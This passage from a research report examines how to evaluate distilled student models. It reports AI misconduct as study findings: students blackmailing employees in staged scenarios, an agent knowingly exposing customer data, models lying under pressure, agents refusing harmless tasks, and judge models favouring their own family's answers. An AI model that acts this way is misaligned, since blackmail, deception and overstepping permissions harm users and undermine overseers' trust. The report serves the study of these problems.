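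Much of the difference between the two students came from about 2 percent of positions in the answers, where the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "hold". Leaving these positions out of the loss shrank the difference by 59 percent for Granite and 29 percent for Qwen, while leaving out the same number of random positions did not shrink it noticeably. Having another model paraphrase all the answers did not remove the difference, so a developer cannot count on a second rewriter to remove a teacher's habits from its corrections.

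The transfer did not consistently change how often students complied with harmful requests, and it was weaker when the teachers were versions of Mistral-Small. Tang and Yen deliberately made the teachers differ, so two ordinary assistants may differ less.

On-policy training uses no text from the teacher, but it may not prevent the student from picking up the teacher's traits. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), students learned to speak only Spanish from a teacher instructed to do so in most training set-ups, but not in on-policy training with reverse KL, a loss that penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. Tang and Yen used a similar loss, and their students still picked up the teachers' tendencies to accept or avoid harm. Granite, one of the students, avoided harm in 33 percent of cases after a harm-accepting teacher scored its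 answers, and in 43 percent after a harm-avoiding teacher scored them.

### Transferring the skill without the habit

A developer may want a student model to learn a strong teacher's skill but not its habits. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) call this distillation for capabilities and describe several methods they tested at Redwood Research. The teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B with a system prompt that made it prefer owls, wolves or elephants, as a harmless stand-in for misalignment. The student was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Sixty percent of the training answers were replies to everyday chat prompts, and 40 percent were solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers removed every answer that contained the animal's name or a related keyword, or that a judge model flagged.

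| Training | Names the teacher's animal as its favourite (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40 |
| 16,000 examples, once each | 34 | 77 |
| 1,000 examples, 16 times each | 2 | about 77 |
| 16,000 examples with paraphrased prompts | 22 | 78 |
| 16,000 examples with answers paraphrased in sections | 11 | 73 |
| 16,000 examples with answers paraphrased whole | 5 | 53 |

Training on fewer examples, repeated to keep the number of steps the same, preserved the gain in mathematics but almost eliminated the preference. So a model can improve at mathematics by learning from a teacher while picking up little of that teacher's preference. About 15 percent of the mathematics gain came from learning the required answer format, and Prasanna and colleagues attribute the rest to real skill.

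Paraphrasing the answers reduced the preference but also lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell most when the student rewrote each answer in one pass and shortened many solutions. Replacing some of the teacher's answers with the student's own reduced both the preference and the skill.

Inoculation prompting also kept the mathematics gain. The developer trains the student under a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, so that the student associates the trait with the prompt, and then removes the prompt. The method worked well only when the prompt named the specific preference, which a developer cannot do for a habit nobody has noticed.

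The design made it easier to separate mathematical skill from the preference for owls than it might be to separate skill from alignment elsewhere. Mathematics solutions alone had transferred little of the preference, so the researchers added the chat answers to transfer it. The skill and the preference therefore came largely from different examples, whereas one sentence of a medical correction may contain both medical knowledge and a habit. A stated liking for owls is also a much simpler trait than misalignment, and it may reflect little more than a word the model produces readily.

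Prasanna and colleagues suggest that repetition works because the student memorises particular wordings instead of learning the faint pattern that runs through many answers. If so, training repeatedly on a few corrections could weaken the alignment gain along with the teacher's habits, because a general readiness to warn users may also depend on a pattern spread across many corrections.

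## Measuring what the student tends to do apart from what it can do

Comparisons between arms rely on test scores, and scores on safety tests depend on the student's ability as well as its conduct. Suppose a test gives the student access to a company's email and counts how often it blackmails an employee. A student that doesn't notice it has leverage gets the same score as one that notices and declines to use it. Training on corrections can change both how often the student notices its leverage and what it does when it notices, so an evaluator has to measure the two separately.

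### Splitting the rate of a bad act

To commit a bad act, a student has to see the opportunity and be able to take it. The rate of bad acts is therefore

$$P(\text{bad act}) = P(\text{sees the chance and can take it}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{sees the chance and can take it})$$

The conditional probability at the end is the student's propensity. Suppose a strong teacher's corrections make a student less inclined to blackmail but also better at reading long documents. An evaluator runs the email test 100 times before training and 100 times after.

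| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the student sees the chance and can take it | 20 | 60 |
| Runs in which it blackmails | 10 | 15 |
| Raw rate of blackmail (%) | 10 | 15 |
| Propensity (%) | 50 | 25 |

The raw rate rises by half although the propensity has halved. To see how much each contributed, let $a$ be the share of runs in which the student could act and $p$ its propensity, with 0 for before training and 1 for after:

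$$a_1p_1 - a_0p_0 = (a_1-a_0)\,\frac{p_0+p_1}{2} + (p_1-p_0)\,\frac{a_0+a_1}{2}$$

Greater ability added $0.4 \times 0.375$, or 15 points, and lower propensity subtracted $0.25 \times 0.4$, or 10 points. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because a student that reasons less well after training on a distant teacher's answers may miss more chances to misbehave and so look safer, even though its propensity hasn't changed.

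The 40 extra runs in which the trained student sees the chance may differ from the original 20. If they offer weaker leverage, propensity could fall only because the temptation is smaller. It is safer to run each scenario several times and compare propensity only on scenarios where the student saw the chance both before and after training.

Propensity is the right measure of what the corrections taught. A developer deciding whether to release the student still needs the raw rate of blackmail, because the student blackmails more people after training than it did before.

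### Models that miss the opportunity

Olmo 3 probably scored low for blackmail in Google DeepMind's teacher-swapping experiments because it didn't notice the opportunity. Google DeepMind had a judge model read each model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) and reports in an appendix how often each one recognised the chance to blackmail. Olmo almost never did, so its low blackmail rate is weak evidence of what it would do if it noticed.

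The result for Gemini 3 Flash trained on the Olmo data is more informative. It recognised the chance to blackmail only slightly less often than the other students, but had the lowest rate of blackmail when it did. The Olmo answers seem to have lowered the student's tendency to blackmail, even though Olmo itself is a poor example of restraint.

A model can recognize an opportunity for blackmail without mentioning it in its chain of thought, and a model inclined to blackmail is probably more likely to mention it, so the recognition rate may partly measure propensity. An evaluator can avoid this problem by asking the student, in a fresh prompt, what someone could use as leverage in the same emails.

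*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) uses a separate question of this kind to test whether models understand that their conduct was wrong, asking each model to judge its own misaligned runs afterward. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview called 22 of its 23 runs unethical, and GLM-5.1 called 19 of its 20 unethical. Ignorance of ethics therefore cannot explain most of these runs, although judging a finished run is easier than noticing a problem during a task.

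Some tests build the distinction into their scoring. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, collected 700 risky moments from real use of phone apps and had eight AI agents choose the next action. In one case the user wants to download a song and the screen demands a paid subscription. Asking the user is safe, tapping the subscription button is unsafe, and tapping somewhere irrelevant is neither. The results for four of the agents, on the 684 cases that a program could score, were:

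| Agent | Success on ordinary phone tasks (%) | Safe (%) | Unsafe (%) | Neither (%) | Safe share of relevant actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 88.0 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 31.4 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |

AutoGLM and Gemini took unsafe actions about equally often, but a third of AutoGLM's relevant actions were unsafe, compared with a seventh of Gemini's. AutoGLM's unsafe rate was low mostly because it often took no relevant action. Across the eight agents, success on ordinary tasks had a correlation of 0.91 with taking any relevant action, but only 0.24 with the share of relevant actions that were safe. When the researchers withheld the screenshots on a subset of cases, the average unsafe rate fell from 13.0 to 4.1 percent because the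 agents could no longer see what to tap, not because they had become more careful.

However, the rate of "neither" reflects more than inability. It rose for four of five models when a new prompt allowed them to act without asking wherever the user's instruction already gave permission. Gemini's rate rose from 30.0 to 46.5 percent.

### Correlating safety benchmarks with general capability

Most safety benchmarks report a single score, with no record of what the model noticed or could do. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for signs that such scores depend on ability by comparing many models. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. Their method has three steps:

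1. Collect the scores of $m$ models on $b$ capability benchmarks in a matrix $B$, and rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the first principal component, $\text{PC}_1$, which is the direction in which the models differ most. The capability score of model $i$ is $(B \cdot \text{PC}_1)_i$, a weighted sum that gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models well.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the rankings.

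They used 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MedQA. For 26 chat models, the first component captured 71 percent of the variation in scores. In the correlations below, a higher safety score always means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models looked less safe.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 0.79; 0.62 |
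| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Coping with misleading or altered text | ANLI; AdvGLUE | 0.82; 0.66 |
| Social bias | Discrim-Eval; CrowS-Pairs; BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 0.33; 0.29; −0.37 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Ethical conduct in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
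| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 0.68. Ren, Basart and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge such as ETHICS largely measure capability, while tests of propensity such as MACHIAVELLI measure something else. They advise measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability, because intuition did not predict it reliably.

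The choice of metric can decide the result. Among chat models, the Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU. For another measure, root mean squared calibration error, the figure was 0.20. Applied to the answer a model chooses, the Brier score is the sum

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(q_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_c\big[q_c(1-q_c)\big]$$

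where $c$ is the model's confidence and $q_c$ is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Only the squared difference measures calibration. Suppose a student is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence. Its score is 0.24, where lower is better. If it learns enough medicine to be right 90 percent of the time and reports 90 percent, its score improves to 0.09, although its calibration was perfect throughout. Ren, Basart and colleagues consider the Brier score acceptable for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but that assumes the method leaves accuracy alone, which training on corrections may not.

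The method drew criticism when the team presented it in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). A commenter, shash42, objected that newer models tend to have both more capability and more safety training, so the correlations may only describe how development has gone so far. Choosing different models could also change the correlations. The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations do not show cause and depend on the set of models. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, proposed reporting how widely the scores vary. If every model scores between 80 and 82 on a safety test, even a perfect correlation with capability accounts for a difference of only two points.

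In later results, the correlation between capability and safe behavior varied with the choice of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined MMLU and GPQA into a capability score for 21 models. The score's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in staged scenarios was −0.44. With 19 more models, it was −0.16, though the difference could be chance. Among models from the same developer, the correlations were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, averaging −0.14.

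### What the correlations leave open about one training run

A correlation across models compares models that differ in size, pretraining and post-training. A study of corrections changes one model in one way, so that model's benchmark score and capability need not change together as they do across models. For example, TruthfulQA scores had a 0.81 correlation with capability, but Llama 2's score rose sharply when Chen, Perin and colleagues retrained only its output layer, which can hardly have added much knowledge.

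A low or negative correlation between a benchmark and capability does not rule out ability as the cause of a gain. More capable models were more sycophantic in 2024, yet a student that learns the three-month rule for infant fevers has better grounds for contradicting a parent who thinks 38.6 °C is harmless. The correlations can help an evaluator choose benchmarks and decide which ones most need an accompanying ability test, but they cannot explain a particular gain.

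### Incoherent answers that a classifier reads as unsafe

Lost ability can also make a student look less safe than it is. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models on harmless data and asked them 1,840 harmful questions from existing benchmarks. They used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, to label the answers. For each dataset, the figures below come from the version of the model that did best on the task it was trained on.

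| Training data | Form of the training answers | Qwen3-4B: answers judged unsafe (%) | Qwen3-8B: answers judged unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School maths | Worked solution | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science with reasoning | Explanation and a letter | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Reading comprehension | "True" or "False" | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Multiple-choice science | A single letter | 48.7 | 35.8 |

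The apparently serious loss of safety in the bottom row comes at least partly from Llama Guard marking replies unsafe when they could not help anyone do harm. Models trained on the multiple-choice questions often answered the harmful questions with a single letter too, and Llama Guard judged many of these letters unsafe. It also judged "FALSE" unsafe when a Llama model trained on true-or-false questions gave that reply to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder.

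The conclusions also changed with the benchmark and the evaluator. After training on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of questions from BeaverTails. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on general instructions, Llama Guard judged fewer of its answers harmful as training went on, while a second evaluator found that the model complied with more requests. Both evaluators could be right, because a model can comply with a harmful request by giving general information that does no damage. Anyone testing the student therefore has to decide in advance whether the corrections should make it refuse more often or give less harmful answers.

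These errors could easily distort a comparison with value-free data. A control student trained on word counts may answer a safety question with a number. If a classifier labels the number unsafe, the student trained on corrections will look better than it should. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, because incoherent text usually scores high. It also makes sense to count incoherent answers separately, as with refusals, and to read a sample of them.

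### Misalignment without a loss of knowledge

Propensity can also change a great deal while measured knowledge stays almost the same. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mild trivia error might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. As the mathematics answers went from mildly to extremely wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent to over 60 percent. General capability fell little, apart from a modest drop on MMLU after some of the trivia training.

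A second experiment was closer to ordinary knowledge updating. The team picked 12 facts the model firmly believed, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and trained it to assert the opposite of one fact at a time. They also trained a probe on the model's internal activity to estimate how strongly it represented a statement as true. The more strongly the trained model still represented the real fact as true, the more misaligned it was. The correlation was 0.96, excluding one outlier, a fact about Pluto.

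The team tested capability for two of the 12 facts. MMLU scores stayed within about one point of the original model's, so lost knowledge does not explain the misalignment. But instruction-following scores were 5 to 8 points lower than those of a model trained on the true version of the fact. An evaluator who looked only at multiple-choice scores would have seen almost no change, as with the students that Epifano trained on bad medical advice.

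The result seems to conflict with that of Domingues and colleagues, whose models gave no misaligned answers to the eight open questions after training on wrong maths. The two studies used different models, and their training data may also have differed in how wrong it was. The degree of wrongness made a large difference in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments.

A true correction that contradicts one of the student's firm beliefs may look no different to the student from a false statement. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues raise this possibility for knowledge updates in general, but they did not test it because the facts they implanted were all false. When the training answers came from a coherent account of a world in which the false claim was true, the model was less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts. A correction that explains why 38 °C matters in a young baby might likewise be safer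 than one that only states the threshold. An evaluator can check whether the student has accepted a correction by comparing the probabilities it gives to the old and new answers in a multiple-choice question.

### Choosing an ability test for each safety test

The best paired test removes the temptation to behave badly and keeps the rest of the situation the same. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents by pairing each of its 212 risky tasks with a harmless twin. For example, one risky task is to merge code that has failed a required check, and in its twin the code has passed. A risky task counts toward an agent's safety score only if the agent completed the twin in all four attempts. With the same coding tool, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both passed 97.2 percent of the twins, but Qwen3.8-Max caused harm at least once in four attempts on 24.3 percent of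 its eligible tasks, and GPT-5.6-Sol did so on 63.6 percent. Differences in ability to do the work cannot explain a gap that large.

The twin does not show whether the agent noticed the risk, so an evaluator has to check that separately. In one run, Kimi K3 wrote that a requested change would expose customers' data, considered pausing, and went ahead because its instructions told it to work autonomously. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may fail a twin because it refuses a harmless task, not because it lacks the skill. It is best to compare a student before and after training only on tasks whose twins it passed both times.

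Refusal tests need harmless requests that are as difficult as the harmful ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 can look less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 is unable to design a weapon. AgentHarm has a similar problem because it scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score. Inability may be part of the reason, but not every weak model did well.

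Harmless requests also expose a student that has learned to object to everything. On R-Judge, where a model must judge whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores 0.69 on the benchmark's main metric. Five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested scored lower.

To measure deception apart from knowledge, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a model the same question with and without pressure to lie, and takes the answer given without pressure as what the model believes. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs but to be less honest (the rank correlation between compute and honesty was −0.60). Better knowledge alone is therefore unlikely to explain a gain on this kind of test.

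An evaluator can also check whether a safety test's scores depend on propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses system prompts to raise or lower a trait such as risk aversion in a model. Telling the untrained student to be careful in one run and reckless in another should change its safety score but not its knowledge. If the score hardly changes, the test may be measuring mostly ability, or the student may be ignoring the prompt.

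| Type of safety test | How far ability alone could produce a gain | Ability test to add |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty that depends on knowledge, such as avoiding misconceptions or admitting uncertainty | Possibly all the way, because a student that knows more says fewer false things and has less uncertainty to admit | Ask for each fact neutrally and compare honesty only where the student's knowledge did not change; report calibration error apart from accuracy |
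| Refusal of harmful requests | Little for blunt requests; more for disguised ones, which the student has to understand. Lost ability can also raise the score | Ask whether each request is harmful; give harmless requests of equal difficulty; count incoherent answers |
| Pressure to deceive | Little, if the test compares statements with the student's own beliefs. A student that no longer understands the pressure may look more honest | Ask the same question several times without pressure; ask what the pressured prompt wanted the student to say |
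| Choices as an agent | A great deal. A stronger student may find a legitimate way to finish the task, and a weaker one may miss the chance to do harm or fail to carry it out | Give a harmless twin of each task; ask separately what opportunity or risk the situation contains |

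## Choosing a judge that does not favour the teacher

Many safety tests rely on a judge model. If the judge is the teacher, or is closely related to it, the student can score higher just because its answers have come to resemble the teacher's. Suppose Claude corrects a student's medical answers and later grades the trained student. Claude may rate the new answers highly because they read a little more like its own, whether or not the advice is safer. Comparing scores from before and after training doesn't reveal this bias, because the resemblance appears only after training. Sharma and colleagues faced a similar overlap when they used the same model as critic and evaluator.

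### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this problem and measured it. They write $M_G$ for the model that generates the training data (the teacher), $M_J$ for the judge, and $S_{M_J}(y_S\mid x)$ for the score the judge gives the student's answer $y_S$ to prompt $x$. Preference leakage occurs when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S_{M_J}(y_S\mid x)\,\big|\,M_G \sim_{\text{rel}} M_J\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[S_{M_{J'}}(y_S\mid x)\,\big|\,M_G \not\sim_{\text{rel}} M_{J'}\big]$$

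In words, a judge related to the teacher gives the student higher scores on average than an unrelated judge $M_{J'}$ that is equally good at assessing answers. A judge that is generous to everyone would also satisfy the inequality, so measuring leakage in practice takes a second student for comparison. The definition covers three kinds of relatedness:

- **Same model.** One model writes the training data and judges the student.
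- **Inheritance.** Developers made one of the two models by fine-tuning the other, or by training on the other's outputs.
- **Same family.** The two are versions or sizes of one line, such as GPT, and probably share much of their design and pretraining data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues used SFT to train the pretrained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. These three teacher models then judged the students against each other on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

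With $\text{WR}(i,j)$ for the win rate that the judge related to student $j$ gives to student $i$, the preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{WR}(i,i)-\text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j)-\text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right)$$

where $\text{AVG}(i,j)$ is the mean of $\text{WR}(i,i)$ and $\text{WR}(i,j)$. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's in 55.1 percent of comparisons, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in only 36.8 percent. The score for this pair is 18.4 percent. When two students are about evenly matched, the score is close to the change in win rate from swapping the judges, which here is 18.3 points.

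| Student | Teachers, also serving as judges | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4 | 18.4 |

The bias was large in every pair that included Gemini and close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. Because the score combines the favouritism of two judges, it can't show which one is biased. Human labels for 100 AlpacaEval questions suggested that Gemini was the most biased towards its own students and Llama the least.

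Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between judge and data generator | Average leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| The generator had trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3 |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8 |

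The bias was therefore almost as strong when the judge's style reached the student through an intermediate model. It also grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model, with no threshold below which it disappeared. The smallest students showed the most bias. The bias score with DPO was only 5.2 percent, but in that arm the teachers chose between answers instead of writing them, so the students had less of the teachers' style to copy.

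Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on programming and writing. Among the reasons judges gave for their verdicts, fairness was more affected than completeness. This is a problem for alignment tests, which often require the judge to decide whether a warning was adequate or a refusal reasonable.

The judges favoured their own students' answers even though they could identify those answers only about as well as by guessing. The answers did contain traces of their source, since a small text classifier trained to identify the teacher picked the right one of three 82.4 percent of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features lowered the score from 17.5 to 9.0 percent for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, but only from 18.8 to 14.6 percent for the Llama and Gemini pair.

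### Favouritism in newer judges

Newer models still favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. The difference ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the models which of them had written each answer reduced the bias slightly.

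Some of this favouritism could plausibly extend to the teacher's student, even though the student is a different model. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges on answers from other models in their own families. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the related judge than from the unrelated ones, and adding human quality labels to the analysis did not shrink the effect. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, with tokens about twice as probable on average. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent, although this does not prove that predictability caused it. SFT on a teacher's answers should also make a student's writing more predictable to that teacher.

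### Length and format

Students often learn from their teachers to write longer answers with more formatting, and even an unrelated judge may reward both. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared news summaries, and the longer one won 74 percent of the decided comparisons. After the team held all summaries to a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won 57 percent. In Ansari and colleagues' medical comparison, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking.

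Longer answers may contain more useful information, so these figures overstate the bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) padded answers without improving them. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, while five judges from 2026 penalised it. An emotional tone or an invented citation could still make the newer judges prefer the worse answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) also found that the direction of length bias depends on the judge. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini 2.5 models preferred expanded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. A fixed penalty for length would therefore correct some judges and make others worse.

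Format had a stronger effect in Soumik's tests. When shown the same content in plain prose and in Markdown with headings and bullet points, four of five judges chose the Markdown 73 to 97 percent of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57 percent of the time, though on only 30 pairs. A student that has learned to use bullet points from its teacher could therefore score higher with most of these judges, whichever company made them.

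### Estimating the bias by swapping judges

An evaluator can estimate favouritism by having a related judge and an unrelated judge score the students of two teachers. In the invented scores below, the related judge comes from the same developer as Teacher A, and the unrelated judge has no connection with either teacher.

| Invented safety scores (0–100) | Related judge | Unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
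| Student of teacher A | 78 | 70 |
| Student of teacher B | 66 | 64 |
| Untrained student | 58 | 56 |

The estimate is the difference between the two judges' gaps:

$$\text{bias} = (78-66) - (70-64) = 6$$

The related judge scores teacher A's student 8 points higher than the unrelated judge does, but it also scores teacher B's student and the untrained student 2 points higher. This suggests that 2 of the 8 points come from general leniency and the other 6 from favouritism. Teacher A's corrections therefore appear to raise the safety score by 20 points under the related judge and by 14 under the unrelated one.

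The related judge's 12-point gap would be a poor measure of bias by itself, because teacher A's student may really be better. Awuni and colleagues found that such gaps correlated at 0.95 with model quality. The measure also needs to remove differences in how generously judges score, since in *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), changing the judge moved a score about as much as changing the model under test.

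Replacing a judge with one from another model family sometimes shows that the original judge had little bias towards its own family. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an alignment benchmark, a Claude judge scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models on a five-point scale. When GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were the judges, Claude models had similar advantages of 0.39 and 0.35 points. After adjustment for how each judge used the scale, the remaining bias was 0.01 points.

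The estimate also needs a confidence interval. Suppose the evaluator calculates the bias separately for each of 400 prompts, and the values have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error is $30/\sqrt{400} = 1.5$, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 9 points. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) also uses an interval to check whether a Claude judge favours students trained on Claude's data. It reports a bias only if the judge differs from a control judge in the predicted direction and the interval excludes zero.

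### Setting up the scoring

The main scores should come from at least two judges whose developers are unrelated to each other, to the teacher and, where possible, to the student. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, for example, excluded the teacher's and student's families and used judges from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral. A judge from an unrelated developer may still favour the teacher if it learned from the teacher. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues) describes how judges trained on a stronger model's evaluations learn to prefer that model's answers. Epifano avoided the most direct overlap by pairing a Gemini rewriter with mainly OpenAI judges. But if GPT-4o, one of those judges, wrote some of the dataset's own good answers, it may have favoured the student trained on them.

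Each judge should score answers against a rubric or a reference answer. For the feverish six-week-old, the rubric might include whether the answer sends the parent to emergency care and whether it recommends broth. The reference answer should come from a medical guideline or a physician, because using the teacher's correction would again reward answers for resembling the teacher's.

A rubric reduces favouritism but does not remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports less self-preference when judges apply yes-or-no criteria than when they compare answers directly. But judges still too often passed their own answers on criteria those answers had failed, even when a program could check the criterion. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, and criteria about communication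 and emergency referrals were more vulnerable than criteria about accuracy. Broad criteria may not help at all. In Ansari and colleagues' study, the bias was 1.26 places without a rubric and 1.22 with one that covered qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

Before scoring, a model unrelated to the teacher should rewrite all outputs, including the untrained student's, in one plain style and at a similar length. Asking the model for a length is unreliable. In Zarei and colleagues' study, only 7 to 60 percent of first drafts came within 10 percent of the target, so a program counted the words and sent drafts back until they fitted. The rewriter must keep every error and omission, because it could otherwise add a missing warning. The evidence for rewriting is mixed. Rewriting lowered most of Li and colleagues' leakage scores, but in their separate test against human labels, neither paraphrasing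 nor telling a GPT-4 judge to be impartial reduced its bias. It is therefore worth scoring both the original and rewritten outputs, especially if the corrections were partly meant to change tone.

Finally, people should grade a sample without knowing which student wrote each answer. The sample should include some answers chosen at random and some on which the judges disagree. For medical advice the graders need medical training, since confident style easily misleads crowd workers. Even experts won't settle every case. The two annotators that Awuni and colleagues retained agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide the judge's particular biases, so overall agreement is not a sufficient check.

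### What agreement between judges does not prove

Judges from different developers can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each question. The effective number of independent votes among $k$ judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

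where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their unanimous verdicts matched the human majority 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Many of the questions were ones on which people disagree, but Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0, for choosing the better of two answers.

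The judge swap would also miss the bias if both judges favoured the same style. Suppose the unrelated judge in the invented example favours teacher A's style as much as the related judge does, and gives A's student 76 instead of 70. The estimated bias is then $(78-66)-(76-64)=0$, although both judges have added 6 points for style. A shared preference like this could explain the near-zero leakage between GPT-4o and Llama, and some of the agreement about Claude models in *Pressure Reveals Character*.

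To test whether an unrelated judge favours the teacher's style, the evaluator can rewrite the untrained student's answers in that style while keeping all their faults, and have people confirm that the faults remain. If the judge's score rises from 56 to 62, style alone can add 6 points, so a gain of that size after training on corrections is not evidence of safer advice.

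## Testing new situations and later training

Even an unbiased judge can score only the answers to the questions an evaluator asks. If those questions resemble the training prompts, a lower rate of bad answers may mean only that the student has learned to respond to prompts of that kind. For example, the parent of the six-week-old will get the right answer from a student that has become more protective of children in general, but also from one that has only learned to send feverish babies to a doctor.

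In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the pretrained Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. Both copies then went through supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations about cheese. The affordability copy went on to prefer cheaper items when asked about art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural policy. An evaluator who asked only about cheese would have had little chance of telling the two copies apart.

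### Training with reasons and training with examples

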